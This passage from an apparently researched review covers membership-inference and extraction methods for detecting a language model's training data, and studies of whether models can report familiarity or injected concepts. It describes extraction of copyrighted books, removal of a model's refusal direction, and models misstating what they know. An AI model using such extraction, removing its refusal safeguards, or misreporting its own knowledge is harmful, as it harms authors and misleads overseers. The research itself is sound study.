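The perplexity scores in the same comparison suggest that Zaree and colleagues used a heavily filtered version of MIMIR. Perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss, reached 0.64 on Wikipedia and 0.88 on GitHub. In LUMIA's tests, the loss reached 0.67 and 0.88 with the strict filter but only 0.52 and 0.68 with the light one. If Zaree and colleagues did use a strict filter, their results don't come from a fair random split, and the highest figures may reflect how unusual the remaining non-members are. AttenMIA does outperform perplexity on every source, but LUMIA's 0.98 on PubMed with the strict filter shows that a large advantage over the loss may not hold with a lighter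 one.

Zaree and colleagues also repeated the GitHub and Hacker News tests on versions of Pythia whose developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data. Models memorize repeated texts more strongly, so this should have made members harder to detect, but AttenMIA's AUROC changed by at most 0.02. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defense against their method. The result could also mean that the method mostly detects differences between member and non-member texts that don't depend on how often a text appeared in training, or that few of the sampled texts had duplicates.

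The paper also makes conflicting predictions about how altering a text affects attention. It predicts in one place that attention will shift more for members, because the change turns a memorized text into an unfamiliar one, and in another that attention will stay more stable for members. The network can use a difference in either direction, so the improvement it gets from altered texts doesn't support either account of memory.

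In another experiment, Zaree and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, 14,000 short openings from web pages and compared its continuations with the original pages. AttenMIA's score had a correlation of 0.48 with the amount of overlap, compared with 0.32 for the best of the simpler scores. This is some evidence that attention reflects memorized wording. However, the researchers calculated the correlation from only the 1,000 continuations with the most overlap and the 1,000 with the least, which makes it higher than it would be over the whole set. In one of their two examples, the model reproduces an alphabetical list of countries. It could have learned that list from any of thousands of pages, so reproducing it doesn't show that one particular page was in the training data.

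### Individual neurons

Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, look at which neurons become active. Their method, NA-PDD, starts with 100 known training texts and 100 known non-training texts, and counts a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold. A neuron that is active on at least one and a half times as large a share of the training texts is a "member neuron", and one with the opposite preference is a "non-member neuron". For instance, a neuron that is active on 60 of the training texts and 30 of the others is a member neuron. The score for a new text is

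score = (share of member neurons that are active) / (share of non-member neurons that are active)

averaged over the layers where the two kinds of neuron are most unequal in number.

None of the three test sets splits members and non-members at random:

| Test set | How non-members differ from members | NA-PDD |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later dates | 0.72–0.76 |
| ArxivMIA | Later dates | 0.57–0.59 |
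| CCNewsPDD | Machine-rewritten versions of news articles | 0.92–0.997 |

Tang and colleagues created CCNewsPDD so that dates wouldn't distinguish texts in the training data from texts outside it. All of its articles come from August 2017. To obtain texts that couldn't have been in the training data, they altered half of the articles by translating them into French and back, replacing 15% of the tokens, or having another model rewrite them.

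That removes the difference in dates but introduces another, because all the members are original articles and all the non-members have been rewritten by machine. Translating a text into French and back tends to leave unusual word choices, and replacing single words can make a sentence slightly incoherent. The neurons that NA-PDD selects could be responding to this awkwardness. A fairer version would rewrite the members too and train the model on the rewritten versions, so that both groups had the same awkwardness.

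The lowest result may therefore be the most informative. NA-PDD reached only 0.57 to 0.59 on the scientific abstracts in ArxivMIA, and abstracts from different years are probably harder to tell apart than reports of different events. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble memorizing technical texts. Another possibility is that ArxivMIA contains fewer clues about which texts are new.

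### Texts added by fine-tuning

In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026) separate members from non-members without relying on dates or rewriting. They collected 6,000 each of Wikipedia pages, news stories and scientific papers, all from after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They fine-tuned each model on some of these texts and used the rest as non-members. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they tested the fine-tuned model itself, so their classifier didn't have to transfer to the original model.

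The classifier uses the activations at the last token across all layers. It learns to place members close to each other and far from non-members. Its AUROC was around 0.98 or higher for most combinations of model and source. On the Wikipedia pages, it reached 0.99 for the largest version of GPT-2, compared with 0.69 for Min-K%.

Since both groups come from the same pool, this is the best evidence that activations can carry information about membership that the output probabilities show only weakly. A control is also easy to run, because the original model, before fine-tuning, has seen neither group. The same procedure should give about 0.5 on that model, and a higher figure would mean that the two groups differ in some other way.

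A novel in the main training data is much harder to detect than a text used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses a small set of texts at the very end of training. In the main training run, one novel is a tiny part of an enormous collection, and later training can weaken any trace it left.

### A fairer test for the main training run

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a much more strictly controlled test set for OLMo 2, an open model whose full training data is public. The test set covers three stages of training, from the first general run to the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and removed any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token runs with it. Then they chose members to match the non-members in length and vocabulary, and in date and quality where they could measure those.

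To check the result, they trained a classifier on the words alone. Its AUROC averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. They then tested 18 membership methods, and the best averaged 0.68. Much of that came from curated math problems, which were far easier to detect than other material. On general pretraining data, the best simple scores had AUROCs of only around 0.6. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts in the training data with those outside it, the AUROC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a badly constructed test can affect the score more than membership itself does.

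All of these methods use the model's outputs, and a few also fine-tune the model, but none uses its activations. Researchers could run LUMIA, memTrace, AttenMIA or NA-PDD on the same texts, and a score well above 0.68 would be much stronger evidence than any result on WikiMIA. They would still need the control model, because in some sources the members fell just above the quality threshold that OLMo's developers used and the non-members just below it. A probe on a language model's activations might detect that difference, even though a word count can't.

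## What would it take to infer membership from familiarity?

When a group of authors sued OpenAI for allegedly training ChatGPT on their books, part of their evidence was that ChatGPT could summarize the books. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could do this without having seen the book, because the book's Wikipedia article may be enough. For the same reason, a probe that marks the book's hero as familiar is no better evidence that the model was trained on the book.

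### From a character to a book

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". Suppose also that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the web is full of reviews, news and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name on all those pages too and retraining the model.

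As with a model's refusals, how much a familiar name changes the odds that a book was in the training data depends on the ratio of the chance that the name would be familiar if the book was included to the chance if it was not. For Harry Potter, both chances are close to 1, so the odds barely change. A minor character whom no reviewer mentions would be a better test. If, to use invented numbers, a probe marked that name as familiar in 60% of models trained on the book and 5% of the others, the ratio would be 12, and a 50% chance of membership would rise to 92%. Measuring the actual rate for the second group would require models known not to have been trained on the book.

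### Quotations and near copies

Testing a passage instead of a name narrows the possible sources, but passages also get copied. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag samples that closely resemble a training sample but were not in the training data. They conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar samples the model has memorized, but not which of them it was trained on.

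Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted passages that overlapped only in part, the share completed fell to about 1%. Most of the surviving completions came from near duplicates, from shorter overlaps, or from text that anyone could continue, such as a sequence of numbers.

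Before anyone can test whether a text was in the training data, they need to define what that means. A novelist may not care whether the developer copied the novel from a bookshop's file or a pirate site, but would care whether the training data included the novel itself or only a long review that quotes it.

### What a single exposure leaves behind

The opposite inference, from an unfamiliar text to an absent one, fails because training on a text once changes a model very little. The strongest tests measure the change by training other models for comparison. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, researchers train many reference models on random halves of a pool of texts. For each text, they can then see what loss to expect from models trained with it and from models trained without it:

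score = (how likely the observed loss is with the text) / (how likely it is without the text)

Suppose a model's loss on a text averages 3.00 if it was trained on the text and 3.05 if it wasn't, and in both cases follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A loss of 2.98 is then about 2.5 times as likely if the model was trained on the text as if it wasn't.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test membership inference. In the main test, each model made a single pass through about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. With 128 reference models per test, the AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with 0.553 for the largest model. The amount of training text made a difference. A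 model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 after a single pass through about 1 million texts, instead of the 7 million the rule recommends. The attacks also worked better when training text was repeated. A small model gave 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, and a somewhat larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. Half of the pool was in the training data, so picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500 members. In the final version of the paper, Hayes et al. add that many decisions about individual texts are no more stable than a coin flip, because they change with the randomness of training.

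One experiment removes most of the remaining doubt about what is being measured. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens. They used the same data in the same order as the developers but replaced about 0.2% of it with their own documents. These came in pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair was included. The developers' original model, which was trained on neither document, served as a comparison.

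In 85% of 4,832 pairs of new documents, each inserted once, the inserted document gained more than its partner. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average, but the gain varied widely between documents. Comparing the model with its twin gave an AUROC of 0.767. With a single threshold for all documents, this comparison caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and a refined score caught 8.8%. Among short, formulaic posts from the question site StackExchange, a separate threshold caught 52%. Scores that used no second model were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57.

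A negative result from a test that catches 3.8% of members is almost no evidence that a document wasn't in the training data. If the chance that it was in the data was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it to 49%.

More copies make a text easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues detected 6, 14, 41 and 79% of scientific papers inserted one, two, four and eight times, at the same false-positive rate, though with only about 100 pairs at each level. Later training weakens the effect, and documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into training sets of 100 and 500 billion tokens, and the models memorized the same text less well in the larger set.

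Without a twin for comparison, a text can be hard to detect even when the training data contains many copies of it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often sentences from six classic novels occur in OLMo 2's main pretraining data. A model's loss separated these sentences from absent ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, and sentences with hundreds of copies were no easier to detect than sentences with fewer than ten. Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83. But famous lines are common in every large collection of text, so the test can't separate the effect of exposure from whatever else makes them easy to predict. Banaei's result probably differs mostly because comparison with a twin cancels out how predictable a text is, though the short length of Nik Khah's sentences (10 to 16 words) may also contribute.

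None of these studies used activations, and Banaei's pairs would be a good place to test a probe.

### Ten thousand texts

Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 (1%) were in the training data. The test detects 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a little better than Banaei's refined score. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 10 of the 109 flagged texts are members, and the test misses the other 90 members.

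The same test looks much better when members are common:

| Members among the 10,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 91% |

Published tests usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row. At the cutoff Hayes and colleagues used, 713 of every 1,000 flagged texts were members, but only about 24 would be in a pool with 1% members. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 79% of the documents flagged by their simpler score would be members if half of the pool were, 17% if members made up 5% of it, and 0.8% if they made up 0.2%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also finds that precision drops when members are rare and models generalize well, and that the texts with the most extreme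 scores differ from run to run.

For nine in ten accusations to be right in the 1% case, the test could raise only about one false alarm among the 9,900 non-members. Showing that the false-alarm rate is that low would take about 9,000 comparable texts known to be absent from the training data, because a few hundred are too few to measure a rate of one in 9,000.

The starting share is a judgment about each case. If court documents show that a developer downloaded a library of books, a book from that library has high odds of being in the training data before anyone looks at the model.

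### The missing comparison

An outsider can't obtain even the 1% figure in this example. Zhang and colleagues define the false-positive rate for a text as the chance that the test would flag it in a model trained without it. Measuring this directly means retraining the model many times without the text. An outsider has neither the data nor the money to do that for a large commercial model.

Researchers usually estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other texts known to be absent from the training data, but that rate can differ from the rate for the text in dispute. In an extreme hypothetical case from Zhang and colleagues, models that never saw the disputed text have a loss on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while every other absent text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false-positive rate appears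 to be zero, even though it is 50% for the disputed text.

The other texts also tend to differ in date or style, which is distribution shift again. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, none of them are members. An author could compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but a final version usually reads better than a draft. Nik Khah made a much smaller change, replacing one word in each of 92 sentences from the novels with a near-synonym, and the models still predicted the original better in more than 90% of cases. The advantage was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it mostly reflects the novelist's choice of words.

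Several groups have tried to correct the comparison with statistics. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats inclusion in the training data like a treatment in a medical trial. Nobody can observe the same text both in and out of one model's training data, so the effect on a single text is unknown. Researchers can estimate the average effect if inclusion was as good as random among texts with the same measured features, and if every kind of text could have been either included or left out. With a cutoff date, no later text could have been included, so the correction works only if dates matter solely through features that old and new texts share. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and Even, 2026) uses similar ideas to put conservative bounds on how much a model leaks. These approaches help evaluate a method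 or a model, but they can't establish whether a particular book was in the training data.

Another proposal is to have a language model write the comparison texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) takes this approach because even randomly chosen blog posts by a single author differed detectably from that author's other posts. Machine-written text introduces other differences, which the method then has to correct for.

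### Random canaries

The problem disappears if chance decides what goes into the text before anyone collects it. A publisher could draw one of 1,000 codes at random and hide it in an article's web page, where only a crawler would find it. Such a planted string is called a canary. Later, the publisher scores all 1,000 codes with the model and checks where the real one ranks. If the model never saw it, the real code is no more likely to come first than any other, so

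false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible codes)

where k is the lowest rank the publisher accepts as proof. Accepting only the top 10 of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%, with no need to retrain anything or to know what else was in the data.

The proof works with any score, such as the loss or the output of a familiarity probe, as long as nobody tunes the score with knowledge of the real code. It is therefore the clearest way activations could support a claim about training data. People also don't write web pages about a code, so its familiarity could hardly come from elsewhere.

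The bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. After one exposure, the real code might rank 400th. Repeating the code across many pages would help, though a developer who removes duplicates or hidden text may delete it. Inserting a code now can't help an author whose book went online years ago. Watermarking, which Zhang and colleagues also accept, spreads the random choice through the text by using a secret key to favor certain words.

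### Reproducing the text

For existing texts, Zhang and colleagues recommend extraction, which means getting the model to output a long passage word for word. They give a rough bound on the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

A news paragraph could continue in a vast number of ways, so a model that produces the exact 50 tokens the journalist wrote has almost certainly seen them. The bound on the probability of a chance match assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely, and nobody can count them.

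Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace that assumption with a measurement. They gave OLMo 2 32B the start of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 newer ones, and checked whether it continued them exactly. They used the newer passages to set the false-positive rate:

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate |
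|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, false positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, only one of the newer passages matched, and its text turned out to have been in the training data.

They also compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They computed the probability that the model would continue each passage exactly and, after removing quotations from older works, used the highest value in the later book as the threshold. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. In *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, only one passage was above it. Extraction alone would have provided no real evidence that the model was trained on that book.

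These comparisons rely on newer texts, as do the ones Zhang and colleagues reject, and each book has only one control. They are still credible because the effect is so large. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, while a passage that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts has a probability of 10⁻⁵. A difference in style between two books by one author is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 orders of magnitude. By contrast, the effect in Banaei's experiment is only 2%, so almost any mismatch could hide it or produce a similar result.

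Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so much of the text that Cooper and colleagues count as memorized would never be generated in practice. A membership test can also flag texts that are not extractable in practice. Of the 713 members that Hayes and colleagues identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

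### Claims that need less evidence

A publisher with thousands of articles can test them as a collection, without having to prove that any particular one was in the training data. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined weak scores over increasing amounts of arXiv text. For Pythia 6.9B, the AUROC was 0.50 for a sentence, 0.70 for a whole paper and 0.94 for a collection of 500 papers. The AUROC for a collection was lower on Wikipedia (0.84) and Hacker News (0.71). In Banaei's experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on the inserted documents. With only an earlier public version of the model for comparison, instead of the twin, it took 87 pairs.

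Adding more texts reduces random error but does not correct a mismatch between the groups being compared. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with sets of 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other papers of the same kind, which raised the likelihood it assigned to an unseen paper. The further increase from inserting a paper was smaller.

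Someone who wants to know whether a developer used scientific papers at all can learn it from that error. Familiarity is better suited to such questions about a subject or type of source than to questions about single texts. For example, familiarity scores followed the popularity of Polish names in Bielik and PLLuM, but hardly in Gemma-4 or Qwen3, which fits what the developers say about their Polish training data. Activations can also give a rough idea of how often a term occurred, to within a factor of ten for most of the terms that Merullo and colleagues tested.

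A publisher who plans ahead can get stronger evidence. For each new article, an editor writes two versions of some unimportant detail, flips a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other private. If neither version has reached the training data, the model should favor the published one about half of the time, even if one version is better written, because the coin is equally likely to pick either. If the model favors the published version in 65 of 100 articles, a result at least that strong would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The publisher could then infer that the wording of at least some of these articles was in the training data, although it might have come from a site that copied them.

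## Could a model put its own familiarity signal into words?

Outsiders can't read a commercial model's activations, but they can ask it whether it has seen a text before. The answer would be useful evidence if it depended on the model's familiarity signal, but two earlier results are discouraging. Gemma 2 leaned toward "yes" even when asked whether it knew an unknown film, and Qwen3 14B answered every question about invented names, although a probe could distinguish them from real ones.

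A gap like this can arise because the parts of the model that choose its words can't use the signal, or because they can but training never taught the model to report it. Even a model whose claims are usually right may be relying on something that only correlates with familiarity, such as how famous a name looks. It would then be wrong about an obscure text that was in its training data.

### What a fair comparison requires

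Directly comparing a model's answers with its internal familiarity signal requires texts or names for which the right answer can be checked against the training data. The researcher asks the model about each item and fits a probe to the model's activations on the same items. As with probes, a classifier that gets only the text serves as a control.

The claim also needs a score that one can compare with the probe's. A model that says yes to everything may still give "yes" a higher probability for the right items:

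score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the score is 0.97 for Michael Jordan and 0.90 for Michael Batkin, the answer is yes for both, but Jordan ranks higher, and AUROC counts that ranking as correct. The question should also be worded in several ways, since stated confidence changes with the wording. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use only one wording.

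No published study appears to have compared a model's internal familiarity signal with its own answer about whether a text was in its training data. Ji and colleagues came closest. Their probe separated old BBC headlines from new ones, but they never asked the model whether it had seen a headline. They did ask Llama-2-7B, "Are you capable of providing an accurate response to the query?" for other tasks, such as translation and summarization. It nearly always said yes, while a probe predicted with 84% accuracy whether the model's response would contain hallucinations.

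Two other studies use part of this design. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) trains a model on a set of sentences and then pairs each with a new one, but measures recognition by which sentence has the lower loss. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) questions a model repeatedly about an entity and infers training-data membership from how similar the answers are rather than from a yes-or-no claim.

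### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

Researchers have done much more work on whether models can predict if they will answer correctly than on whether they can report familiarity. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The estimates were good on questions like those in the training set and carried over partly to other tasks, where they were poorly calibrated. The estimates came from an extra output added to the model, so the method resembles a probe more than a verbal claim.

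Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested claims in words. They asked a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether the model knew the answer, so that it could not simply judge a reply it had just written. Their published rates imply the following:

| Model | Claimed to know, when its answer was right | Claimed to know, when its answer was wrong | d′ |
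|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The last column measures how well the claims separate the two cases, whatever the model's general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(first rate) − z(second rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Claude's score is 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95, and a model that claims knowledge equally often in both cases scores 0. The percentage of claims that match results would be misleading, since Gemini reached 91% but would have reached 93% by saying yes every time. Claude also erred in the other direction, since its answer in the other conversation was right 82% of the time when it said that it didn't know.

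The open models were worse, but training helped. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on whether its claims matched its results, and moved the model's weights toward those of the higher-scoring copies. This raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B. They also taught models invented facts, then trained the claims only on ordinary trivia. The claims about the invented facts improved too, so the training did more than teach the models which well-known subjects they tend to get right.

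A model's claims don't automatically keep up with what it learns. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught new facts to seven models and used the yes/no score above for the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" All seven models answered more questions correctly afterwards, but in six of them the score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B had the largest drop:

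| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answers | AUROC of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 39% | 0.74 |
| After learning new facts | 51% | 0.52 |
| After further training on the claim | 50% | 0.79 |

It seems that the model learns to judge its own knowledge separately from learning facts, and that this judgment can go out of date. If its claim about what it knows came directly from what it had stored, learning facts should have updated the claim too. Fu and colleagues also found that the claim depended most on layers about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 models, whereas earlier work had located stored facts about one third of the way through.

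### Stated confidence and probes

Probes usually outperform a model's stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better in all three subject areas, and their AUROCs were 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) refers to a set of questions on which probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 while stated confidence was near chance. The paper calls this a "readout failure", meaning the information is present in the model but isn't expressed in its stated confidence.

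In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, activations just before the answer predicted the model's stated confidence fairly well but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. There was therefore little information about correctness for a verbal report to lose. A poor verbal report is evidence of a readout failure only if a probe does clearly better on the same questions.

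*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tries to bring a model's stated confidence in line with its internal signal. The researchers replaced the confidence stated in the model's own answers with a probe's score, then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers. For Qwen3-14B, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on others. These large improvements in calibration aren't enough to show that the stated confidence now reflects the internal signal. A model that is right 60% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave 60% as its confidence on every question, even though those statements wouldn't distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from the ones it is likely to get wrong.

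### Reporting an injected concept

When a signal arises naturally from the text, it is hard to know whether a model is reporting the signal or guessing from the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by adding a signal unrelated to the text. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to its activations.

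A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injected vectors didn't make Claude say yes to unrelated questions, so a general push toward "yes" can't explain the result.

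In most trials Claude failed to report the injected concept, sometimes even though the concept clearly affected its reply. With "ocean" injected, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

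*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on open models, counting any report of an injection as a detection. For Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

| Version | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers traced the chat model's default answer of "no" to a group of features that an injection can suppress, much as a known name suppresses the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

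Removing the refusal direction may only have made Gemma more likely to say yes, whether or not a concept had been injected. If the chat model's true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, which could easily be measured as zero, d′ would be about 1.8 both before and after the removal. If so, the chat model could already use the information, but its tendency to deny such things kept that information out of its replies. Even after the removal, though, it both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24% of trials.

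### A readable signal and a report of it

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's answers on the same trials. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers added a vector to the activations on one of them. They then asked which sentence had been altered. They read the probe's input at the token where the model was about to answer, and they made the added vector four times as long as a typical activation. Guessing would be right 11% of the time:

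| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was present where the model forms its answer but had no effect on the answer. Later the model could report the information, without any training on such reports. The result depended on the layer where the researchers added the vector, and the released model was right only 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A probe reached 37% on the network before any training, so a probe can read a signal before a model has learned anything.

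A related experiment shows that a model can fail to report a signal available to it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behavior and could still be read where the model formed its answer. After training to name the state, the model did so without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

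### Reports that follow something else

Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, whatever the cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too.

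That could be because the only other choice was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing an injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't show that a model monitors its own activations, but doesn't rule it out.

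Singh and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to familiarity. An earlier study had asked models to predict how strongly a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, held up inside the model against a false claim in the prompt that the capital was Rome. Llama 3 70B picked the correct level out of three 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, and it was right 50% of the time. They suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are. A model could also use how common names are to judge that it knows Jordan and not Batkin, without consulting its familiarity signal. Kazei cites this work in support of such text-only controls.

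A second model can serve as a control here too, because a model with special access to its own state should predict its own behavior better than another model can. The evidence is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) finds no such advantage when models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The models' judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

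### Tools that turn activations into sentences

A different network can also describe the signal in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one tool for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts. One copy of the model receives an activation in place of a word and writes an English description of it. Another, shortened copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards a close match.

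*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests the tool on things that Qwen3-8B can't or won't state when asked, such as a blogger's age group or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. None of the evaluations tests whether a name or text is familiar, although known and invented names would be easy to add.

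A description such as "a well-known basketball player" would be the tool's description of the activation, not the model's report about itself. The tool is a network with its own weights and training, and Bazzani and Mossing note that such descriptions often contain significant hallucinations. Even a correct description may not reflect a familiarity signal in the activation. An activation for Michael Jordan contains enough information to identify him, and the tool, which started as a copy of the same model, could produce the detail that he is well known from its own weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some published tests, such tools could have answered from the input text alone.

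In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. One could ask such a copy whether a name is familiar to the model, but a failure to report familiarity would not show that the signal is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions have blind spots for particular concepts.

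### A direct test on inserted documents

Banaei and colleagues have built most of what a test of membership claims would need. They randomly chose which document in each pair to insert, so a classifier that reads only the text should do no better than guessing. Base models are hard to question about themselves, but the researchers also ran the full post-training of OLMo 2 on both their model and its twin, and 89% of the average effect on likelihood remained. One could show the resulting chat model both documents in a pair, ask about each one separately, and compare its yes/no scores with a probe's, then ask the twin the same questions for comparison.

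These results would point to different explanations:

| Result on new documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe works, but the claim stays at chance even after training on other documents | The model's words can't draw on the signal |
| The claim is at chance at first but works after such training | The signal was available, but the model had not learned to report it |
| The claim works, but no better than the twin's or a text classifier's | The claim depends on something that goes along with membership |

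The second result would be somewhat ambiguous, because the training might create a new link. Training also can't make a model report what its activations don't hold, which may be why the refusal training of Cheang and colleagues worked poorly on errors that depended on the name. One could check whether a successful claim depends on the signal by changing the signal by an amount that occurs naturally and seeing whether the claim changes too.

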